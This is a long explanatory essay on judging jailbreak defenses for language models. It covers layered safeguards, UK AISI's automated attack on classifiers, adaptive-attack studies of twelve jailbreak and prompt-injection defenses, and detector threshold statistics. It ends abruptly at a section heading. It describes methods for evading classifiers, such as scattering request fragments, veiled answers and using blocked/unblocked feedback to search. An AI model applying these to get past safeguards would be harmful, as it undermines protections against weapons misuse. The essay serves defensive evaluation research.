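# Whether worst-case adaptive attacks are the right standard for deployed jailbreak defenses

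## What a jailbreak defense is and how it is tested

Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add safeguards to keep them from helping with certain kinds of harm, especially cyberattacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that those safeguards were meant to block. A jailbreak defense is any measure the company uses to prevent this. Researchers usually judge a defense by whether it withstands the strongest attacker, someone who knows how it works and can query it without limit. Attackers of a commercial product are more constrained because they pay for their queries and can lose their accounts. Stricter defenses also block more harmless requests. People therefore disagree about whether a deployed system should be judged against the strongest attacker.

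*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) describes an automated attack by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. A team of specialists spent months developing the attack, which used hundreds of thousands of queries from accounts exempt from bans to produce a piece of text that gets a wide range of harmful questions past the filter. It is unclear whether this means the defense failed, because UK AISI notes that on a standard account the repeated flags would likely have led to a ban.

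### The layers of a deployed defense

Whether worst-case adaptive attacks are the right standard depends partly on what counts as the defense. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's announcement ahead of its model GPT-6 Astra, describes layers of trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic lists similar layers for its own models, plus access controls, a bug bounty and a rapid-response process.

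The innermost layer is the model, which developers train to decline certain requests. They also train it on attempted jailbreaks so that it declines those too. On its own, this layer has been the easier one to bypass. UK AISI got past the models' refusals with a basic jailbreak that a person had found, and put its main effort into attacking the classifiers.

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks requests or responses and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's earlier design had one classifier for the prompt and another that checked only the response. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two ways attackers got around that pair. They scattered fragments of a harmful request through harmless text, or they had the model answer in veiled language that made sense only alongside the question. The Anthropic team therefore moved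 to an "exchange classifier", which checks the response in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing. Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so they added a first classifier that needs less compute, screens everything and passes about a tenth of it to the larger one. A false alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange to the larger classifier, so the developer can set the first one to flag generously.

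Probes do a similar job from inside the model. For every token (a word or piece of a word) a language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these and turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are weights and an offset learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. A single odd token could trigger the probe, so Cunningham and colleagues average the sum over consecutive tokens during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a comparable layer. When the activations look suspicious, the system pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check determines whether to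 block it.

The defenses described so far run while the user waits. In offline monitoring, software and investigators review the records afterwards. Much of its value comes from batch-level monitoring, which looks for misuse across many requests or accounts instead of judging each exchange alone. This helps because, as OpenAI explains, a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. Batch-level monitoring can also reveal a long search for a jailbreak, since one blocked request may be a misunderstanding but a hundred thousand variations on it are hard to explain that way.

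Providers use what monitoring finds to act against accounts. OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, block its requests more strictly, remove its access to the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban it. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole application. Anthropic has described 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators found them.

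The outermost layer restricts who can use the riskiest capabilities. OpenAI runs access programs for vetted biologists and security workers, and still monitors their use. With the configuration for vetted defenders, Astra completes 92% of tasks that call for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that a software flaw is real), up from 2.4% without it. Such programs let a company keep its default restrictions very tight without shutting out everyone who has a legitimate need.

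### Which layers the tests cover

Academic tests mostly don't go beyond the classifiers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) is one of the more careful comparisons because it runs 19 attacks and 15 defenses under common rules. It sorts defenses into six stages, from training to a final check on the output, and tests three: input filters, input rewriting, and output filters. Training happens before anyone sends a prompt, and the other five stages fall between a prompt and its response, so no stage covers monitoring an account over time or banning it. The nearest substitute is a cap of 5 to 80 queries per harmful request, which Luo and Han justify partly by the attacker's risk of detection.

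When people run a model on their own machines, no company moderates the traffic or looks for abuse, so a test that leaves out those protections is accurate. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defenses on models of this kind. For a model behind a company's interface, the same set-up measures only part of the protection. Some company figures are also partial. OpenAI's published jailbreak scores for Astra, for example, cover the model's own refusals, with the production safeguards switched off.

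Leaving out bans can also be deliberate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a structured argument a developer might make that misuse risk is low. Bans would be kept out of the main test, because red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results become more volatile. Instead, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team estimates the right penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. UK AISI's exempt accounts fit the part of this procedure that leaves out bans, but without the separate team's estimate, nobody knows what penalty to add.

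### What the attacker can see

Tests also differ in what the attacker can learn from each attempt. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to a prompt would move the model towards the forbidden answer. An attacker with the weights hardly needs a jailbreak, because they can remove the guardrails altogether, as Davies notes in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's testing. Gradients also matter for closed models, because attackers can use them to develop a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one. In Luo and Han's test, the most effective prompts of this sort got 44 of 100 harmful requests past Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, within 15 queries each, while only 5 got through without such prompts.

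A classifier's score, a number rating how harmful a prompt is, gives an attacker less information than gradients do, but it still shows which of two blocked wordings came closer to passing. Ordinary users do not see these scores. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that Anthropic gave them to government red-teamers and that this sped up the discovery of weaknesses.

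Black-box access usually means that the attacker sees only the model's text responses. A partial refusal or a vague answer still gives the attacker a hint about what to try next. When a classifier guards the model, the attacker may learn only whether each attempt was blocked. According to UK AISI, most earlier automated attacks fail under this condition because, when the classifier blocks every variant, the attacker cannot tell which variants are slightly better.

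Companies often give their testers more access than outside attackers have. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms "grey-box" access to Astra, with feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. In much of its internal red-teaming, testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' policies. A break found with this access proves that the weakness exists, but it doesn't show how long an outsider would need to find it.

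### The measures

A static test runs a fixed list of known jailbreak prompts against a defense. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense being tested. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and a failure shows that the defense misses known attacks. Pratap and colleagues tested six defenses this way, using 100 publicly circulating prompts that they deliberately did not tailor to any defense. One of the defenses flags statistically improbable text, which works on the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. It caught none of these fluent prompts in 3,000 records.

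Passing a static test is harder to interpret. On OpenAI's fixed set of high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and its successor Astra 97.3%. OpenAI built the set with automated attackers aimed at its earlier models, so Sol's low score is unsurprising. Astra's score shows that it resists the kind of attacks that worked on its predecessors, including attacks from a program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. It doesn't show how well Astra would resist attacks developed against Astra itself. To test that, OpenAI used attackers that read the model's answers and adjust their attacks. It reports the results by query budget, the number of tries an attacker may make. At a budget of n, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n tries.

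The budget matters more than its place in the small print suggests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack works, and these are different quantities. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others. Averaged over attempts, the success rate is 0.5%, which looks like an excellent defense. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

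$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^n$$

which comes to about 5% for 10 attempts, 39% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. The defense is the same throughout. An attacker who needs one working prompt, and can afford 1,000 tries, faces the last figure.

Real attempts are not independent, and Luo and Han's baseline shows how much that can matter. They repeatedly sent 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak added. Vicuna, an early open model, complied with 58% of them within five tries and 98% within eighty. For Llama 3, the figure rose only from 16% to 27%. If every request had the same independent chance of success on each try, 16% after five tries would have meant about 94% after eighty. Apparently some requests get through easily, while most do not get through at all and repeating them helps little. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than a formula that assumes independence predicts. A one-attempt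 success rate therefore can't safely be converted into a thousand-attempt rate, and two success rates are comparable only when they allow the same number of attempts.

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers worry about it more than a one-off jailbreak because, as Davies puts it, it is a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges that a serious project needs. Studies define the term differently, so "no universal jailbreak found" can be true of a system under one definition and false under another. Cunningham and colleagues gave red-teamers eight target questions about weapons and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A harder goal was to get all eight answered in the detail of an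 unprotected model. In the paid red-teaming of one version of their system, five attacks met the first standard and none met the second. Clymer and colleagues use a still stricter definition, in which a universal jailbreak turns any question into a prompt that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would.

Defenses are also tested for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The measured rate depends on which requests are counted. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system would refuse 0.05% of production traffic, a figure that includes both justified and unjustified refusals. SecureBio, an outside organization that tested Astra's safeguards on biology questions, found that they allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, so they blocked nearly one in twenty. These figures come from different systems and do not show which one over-refuses less. Because most traffic has nothing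 to do with biology, a refusal rate that looks negligible across all users can still be a nuisance to a virologist.

### Two standards

The dispute is over whether a good defense is one that no attacker can break, or one that the attackers it will meet can't break easily enough to matter.

Under the first standard, a defense fails if a single attack works, however much time or money the attack took and whatever access the attacker had. The defenses in the opening case failed by this standard. Under the second, the same attack is evidence of how much time and money it takes to break the defense, and the verdict depends on who would plausibly mount the attack and how much harder the account layer would have made it. Clymer and colleagues show what evidence the second standard requires. Red-teamers plot the hours they spend against the harmful requests fulfilled, and the developer compares this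 curve with an estimate of how long would-be attackers would persist. Their example assumes a novice with less than $30,000. OpenAI's stated aim for Astra fits the second standard. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model built on deep learning, and it wants finding them to take "considerable time and effort".

Both standards have weaknesses. By February 2026, UK AISI had broken every model it had tested, but according to Davies this took anywhere from ten minutes to more than seven hours. The worst-case standard counts all of these models as broken, regardless of the time taken. The cost standard accounts for this difference, but it relies on guesses about attackers' money and patience that a developer can only partly check, and an estimate can become wrong within a month if somebody publishes a cheaper method.

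## The case for testing against the strongest adaptive attack

The argument for judging a defense by its strongest attacker starts with the fact that the attacker moves second. A company has to release a defense before anyone can attack it, so the attacker can study the finished product and choose an attack to suit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why this order matters. If the attacker had to go first and choose a method without seeing the defense, the method would keep producing inputs of the same general kind, and the defender could collect samples and train a model to recognize them. When the attacker goes second, the inputs change with the defense, so the defender has no fixed collection to train on.

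Attackers wrote the prompts in a static test before the defense existed, so a good score, like Astra's on OpenAI's fixed set of biology prompts, measures only how well the defense handles those older attacks.

A company can't rely on keeping its defense's design secret from attackers. Documents leak, employees change jobs, and anyone who can use a system can learn a lot about it by trying things. Cryptographers stopped relying on secret designs long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A cipher can remain secure after such leaks because its users can replace the key. A safeguard classifier's closest equivalent to a key is its weights, but attackers don't need to steal them, because every blocked or answered request gives them a little information about what the classifier blocks.

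Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the burden of proof is heavier for defenders, who must show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker has to find only one that does. They also object to tests that artificially limit the attacker's computing power. In their view, a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

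### How defenses for image classifiers failed

Much of the argument's force comes from research on image classifiers, where one defense after another failed. An adversarial example, in the sense most of this research used, is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The usual way to find one is to compute which small change to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error, make that change, and repeat:

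$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\left(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{normalize}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $y$ is its true label, $L$ is the error the attacker wants to increase, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Proj pulls the image back if a step moves it too far from the original.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were all said to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design left the gradient missing, random or useless. This made the attacker's search fail even though adversarial examples still existed. Using attacks that worked around the problem, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

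One of the broken defenses randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had considered an attack that would account for many more of these random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The two defenses that held up both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. Their published claims were accurate but modest, and the better of the two labelled only 47% of images correctly under attack.

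The same study recommends that a tester with several attacks count, for each image, whichever attack does the most damage. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the classifier labels image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy to report is

$$\operatorname{mean}_x \min_a f(a(x)) \quad \text{rather than} \quad \min_a \operatorname{mean}_x f(a(x))$$

Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on half the images, and the halves don't overlap. The second formula gives an accuracy of 50%, because either attack alone leaves half the images correctly labelled. An attacker who can use both reduces the accuracy to zero, the value the first formula gives.

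Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses whose designers had tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen recent defenses they examined from three leading conferences, even though the designers of almost all of them had run adaptive tests. For most of the thirteen, accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended classifier.

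Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defenses, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had run. Designers had often reused attacks that broke earlier defenses, without working out how to adapt them to their own. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen weren't a random sample, but they reported every defense they had initially selected.

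This record gives reason to doubt a designer's own adaptive test. The thirteen defenses' designers knew about the failures of 2018, and most had tried to avoid repeating them.

### Twelve defenses for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many went back to weaker tests. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warned that the field risked repeating the cycle in which defenses look effective until somebody evaluates them properly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, thought the situation was worse than before, partly because the problems are less clearly defined. Testers can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, which is less clear-cut than whether a classifier has mislabeled an image.

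The largest demonstration came in October 2025 with *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared at USENIX Security 2026. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses and report success rates above 90% against most of them. The designers of most of the twelve had originally reported rates near zero. The team includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some of the case for the worst-case standard comes from inside the companies that have to meet it.

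Only two of the twelve defenses guard against jailbreaks. The other ten guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The attack methods overlap, but a jailbreaker is the provider's own customer and can lose their account, while someone who plants instructions in an email may not have one. Banning the user in that case would only punish the victim.

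The defenses work in four ways:

- Three add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO, one of the two jailbreak defenses, adds wording that an optimization program has tuned to prevent harmful answers.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is the other jailbreak defense, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign deal with prompt injection.
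- Four are separate filters for prompt injection: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Data Sentinel and MELON look for prompt injection with a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, matching them to the defenses. Gradient-based attacks work like those on image classifiers, but text is harder to change in small steps. The researchers found these attacks unreliable and used one only against RPO. In reinforcement-learning attacks, a language model proposes prompts, receives a score for each, and is trained further on the results. In search attacks, a language model revises a pool of candidate prompts, and the program keeps the most promising. The fourth family is attacks by people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

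The attackers had fewer tries than the phrase "strongest attacker" might suggest. The search program could send up to 800 queries per scenario, and the reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five tries for each task. Their access to information was more generous. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing each defense. For the jailbreak defenses, its score also depended partly on the probability the target model assigned to a harmful answer, which a chatbot's users can't see. The search program received the confidence score of each filter it attacked. Participants in the human competition could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them that a defense might be present.

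Both jailbreak defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, failed on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and the gradient attack succeeded on 96% against RPO. The human participants did not attack either defense. Among the prompt-injection defenses, StruQ failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign failed in 96% of cases, compared with the 2% originally reported. Data Sentinel let the attacker switch the model to a different task, and the model did that task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

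The other seven defenses can be added to any model. Nasr and colleagues tested them with several models in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles email, travel and messaging. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded with two of these models, first using AgentDojo's built-in attack and then using the adaptive search.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
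|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns are the best evidence here against static tests. The stock attack never worked on that model, even with no defense, so any defense added to it would have got a perfect score. But the adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases.

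The table also shows that the headline figure needs qualification. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor all lowered the adaptive success rate by a fair amount. Nasr and colleagues tested these seven defenses with four models each, and the search reached a success rate of 90% or more in 14 of the 28 combinations. They believe a larger budget would have raised the other rates, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. PIGuard's protection was partial, and it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

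When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first working attack ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the defense and the model. A paying customer could send that many in an afternoon. Nasr and colleagues refused on principle to limit the attacker, but their result doesn't depend on unlimited queries, though it may depend on the extra feedback the search received.

MELON is one of the few papers to measure how much keeping a defense secret helps. With one open model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and in 95% when the attacker had the full design. Secrecy helped, but it didn't stop most attacks. This broadly fits Kerckhoffs's view that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

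People did better than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one beat the search with 75% and two did worse. Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% succeeded on any model, so an average over submissions would have made MELON look strong, even though participants found 69 working injections in total.

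Newer models do better, at least in a different test. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026), a benchmark, pits language-model attackers against agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker's first message succeeded 0–1% of the time, but success rose to between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker could read the replies and try again for up to 15 rounds. These rates are far below 90%, but the scenarios were different and the attack budget was much smaller, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to better models.

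The benchmark supports the general point, because a one-message test would have missed nearly all the successful attacks. Three attackers combined also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone. The average failure rates, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% for GPT-5.4, were too close to separate the models, but they hid a large difference in one scenario, where attackers succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4.

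The study by Nasr and colleagues covers twelve defenses but provides limited evidence about jailbreak defenses in particular. Neither RPO nor Circuit Breakers resembles the layered protection around a commercial model, and all four filters in the study were prompt injection detectors. UK AISI's attack on the classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI is more directly relevant. Nasr and colleagues also state that they set out to study only whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They grant that filters have practical value because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

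### The objection from realism

Critics of worst-case testing start with unsophisticated attackers. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues surveyed the research on adversarial images and complained that most of it concerned abstract games unconnected to any real security problem. A common example was a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it. They pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

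They also argued that an imperfect defense can be worth having. Companies deploy malware detectors expecting that a motivated attacker can fool them, because many attackers have little economic reason to try. Limits on queries can also be realistic. A social media site might ban someone at the first attempt to upload a forbidden image, so a test that allows the attacker thousands of uploads would be unrealistic. This is an early version of the modern argument about account bans, made several years before ChatGPT.

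A defense that makes a system worse for ordinary users needs a reason to exist, and the paper includes a way of working out when it has one. Suppose a fraction $p$ of inputs come from attackers. The defended model gains $g$ in accuracy on those inputs and loses $\ell$ on ordinary ones. It is the better choice when $p\,g > (1-p)\,\ell$, which means

$$p > \frac{\ell}{\ell + g}$$

In one example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the threshold is 7.1%, so the defense is worthwhile only if attackers supply at least one input in fourteen. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, comments that it is usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is never present or always present. However, the calculation treats every error as equally bad. A chatbot that helps someone build a weapon makes a far worse mistake than one that refuses a student's homework question, and weighting errors by severity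 could make the threshold very low.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses evidence from industry to argue that actual attackers subvert machine-learning systems with simple tactics. The group included people from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence, and their supporting material includes 100 evasive phishing pages and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they couldn't identify a single real attacker who computed gradients.

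Even documented real-world attacks may be weaker evidence of a threat than they seem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US research organization, along with well-known academic examples. In some of these cases the attackers were academics with no malicious purpose, and it isn't clear who else would want to carry out the same attacks.

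People still make this objection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes it for systems that detect network intrusions, arguing that outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and can't query it. The second reason doesn't apply to chatbots, which companies build for outsiders to query.

For language models, the critics now mostly discuss the effort an attack takes rather than gradients. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) borrows the idea of a work factor from classical security, meaning the amount of computation an adversary needs to break in. On this view, a defender should aim to make attacks require more computation than realistic attackers can manage, rather than aim for perfect robustness. *Fair ASR* (2026) counts calls to the target model, because every black-box jailbreak needs them and real attackers have limited access. *Beyond Attack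 Success Rate* (2026) notes that a plain success rate treats a well-known attack that optimizes a prompt over 500 steps the same as another that rewrites it once.

### The reply

The easiest part of the objection to answer is that real attackers lack gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. For attacks on language models, the lack of gradients hardly matters. Most of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran used no gradients of the target, and the people in their competition wrote their attacks by hand.

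A harder problem for the critics is to say who the realistic attacker is. Defenders tend to imagine someone who does what they have prepared for. The designers of the random-resizing defense thought they knew what was computationally possible, and they were proved wrong within months. Gilmer and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although they meant it as a criticism of the usual tests. They took the best defense then known for images of handwritten digits, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break when limited to small changes to each pixel. When they let the attacker alter the background freely, as long as a person could still read the digit, the defense failed on every image. An attacker who didn't know how the classifier worked could also fool it by drawing a random line across the image, after a median of six queries.

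The old tests on images gave the attacker too much information and too little freedom. Someone attacking a chatbot can write anything, and a realistic test has to allow at least that much freedom, so realism can make a test harder for the defense. The remaining argument is about how much information and how many queries the attacker should get, and how to account for the risk of a ban.

A test against today's strongest attacker may also be a fair guide to what ordinary attackers will manage in a year or two. Skill and money matter most for finding a jailbreak, and much less for using one that somebody else has found. Anyone can copy the 100 public prompts that Pratap and colleagues used. If a specialist team spends months on a universal jailbreak and then publishes it, a novice can use it the same day. Finding jailbreaks is also getting easier, partly because programs now do work that used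 to need an expert. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues were sure that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Five years later Nasr and colleagues gave a language model the description of a defense and used it to develop much of the attack, though skilled people still did better.

This is a good reason to run worst-case tests, but I don't think it settles how a company should use them to judge a deployed system. The argument about order assumes the defender moves only once. That is true of a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't take them back. A company that hosts its own model can respond after an attack, and Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that a defender may approach a repeated game quite differently. Also, a novice can reuse a jailbreak only if it still works when they get it.

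The rule against counting the attacker's effort has a similar limit. When Athalye and colleagues said that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no better than one that takes one second, they were considering an attacker working alone on a copy of the classifier, where nine extra seconds hardly matter. On a hosted service, an attack that needs ten times as many queries gives the provider ten times as many chances to notice it.

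### What a successful or failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a jailbreak exists, so it disproves any company claim that none does, no matter how long the attack took or who carried it out. It also sets an upper limit on the resources needed to break the defense, but only for people with the same access and skill. Ordinary attackers don't have the ban-exempt accounts that UK AISI had. One success also doesn't show how many people would find the same jailbreak, or how many would look for it.

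A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because it may mean that the defense is strong or that the attack was poorly done. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) observes that it is difficult to tell whether a defense has removed weaknesses or only made them harder to find. One sign of a flawed test is that an attacker with more information does worse than one with less, since the better-informed attacker could have ignored the extra information. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs, and other researchers began to treat a defense that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the five signs don't cover every case, so passing the checklist isn't conclusive.

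Even a well-run test supports only a weak conclusion. Suppose a red team makes $n$ independent attempts with one method and all of them fail. The highest success rate per attempt, $p$, that is still compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

which gives $p \approx 3/n$. After 1,000 failures the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 further attempts with the same method has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. And the calculation puts no limit at all on a method that the red team never thought of.

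Nasr and colleagues accept that the most an evaluation can do is try as hard as possible to break a defense and fail. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute. No test result can show that a defense is unbreakable, which is what one side wants. The other side wants to know what resources it takes to break a defense, but a failed attack shows only that one team used a certain amount without success. Another team with a better idea might have broken it with less.

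## What deployed classifiers stop, and how many harmless requests they refuse

A classifier that blocks every request will stop every jailbreak, so the share of attacks a classifier stops means little without the share of harmless requests it refuses. The classifier gives each exchange a score, and the system blocks any exchange that scores above a threshold that the developer sets. If the developer lowers the threshold, the system stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests.

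Developers often start with the refusals. They decide what share of harmless requests they are willing to block, score a collection of harmless requests, and place the threshold so that only that share scores higher:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-positive budget, the share of harmless requests the developer is willing to refuse. $C$ is the collection of harmless requests, $s(x)$ is the score of request $x$, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score that a share $1-\alpha$ of the collection does not exceed. With 1,000 harmless requests and a budget of 1%, ten score above the threshold. Every attack that scores below it gets through. To catch more attacks on the same budget, the developer needs a classifier that better separates attacks from harmless requests.

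Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin, a band of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. The margin makes it harder for an attacker to get through by slightly disguising a request. Disguise is easy in biology because legitimate work can look dangerous. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom.

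### Thresholds on realistic traffic

A detector's threshold keeps wrongful refusals within the intended limit only if the harmless requests used to set it resemble the ones users send. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested this in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) with five detectors, four small open models and twelve families of published jailbreak prompts. Four of the detectors use signals inside the model, such as its activations, and the fifth measures how improbable the text is.

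They first set each detector's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on harmless prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. MTK, a recent detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs flagged more than 5%. Setting a threshold with only 200 prompts introduces some chance error, but most of the rates on the first collection of real prompts were higher than chance would explain.

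Setting the thresholds on real prompts instead brought the false positives back to about 5%, but the detectors then missed many more attacks. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The table shows each detector's detection rate at these thresholds, averaged over the twelve attack families, as a range across the four models. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt some detectors to some models, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

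| Detector | Attacks caught at a 5% budget | Attacks caught at a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| GradSafe | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| HiddenDetect | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| Linear probe | 40–71% | 19–42% |
| Improbable text | 12–25% | 9–17% |

Research papers often report a more flattering number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. MTK's average AUROC on Llama 3 was 0.962, where 1 is perfect, yet it caught only 17% of attacks at a 1% budget. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would refuse far too many harmless requests for any company to use.

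A small change in the threshold can also change detection sharply. In one attack family, the prompts end in a string of text optimized by a program. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of these prompts while flagging 5.4% of harmless requests. At a slightly lower threshold, which flagged 7.6% of harmless requests, it caught all the attack prompts, because their scores were bunched just below the first threshold. A developer who reported only one of these settings could make the detector look either almost useless or perfect against this family.

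Adding examples of an attack to a detector's reference data had mixed results. On Llama 3, adding examples resembling the optimized-string family raised MTK's detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered its average detection rate on the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both rates.

The attackers in this study were not adaptive and sent only published prompts, so a determined attacker would probably do better than these figures suggest. The study also counts a prompt as a missed attack even if the model would have given a useless answer. The detectors had to recognize harmful requests on almost any subject. Anthropic's classifiers have an easier task because they cover a few kinds of weapon and the company can check them against its own traffic.

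### The first Constitutional Classifiers

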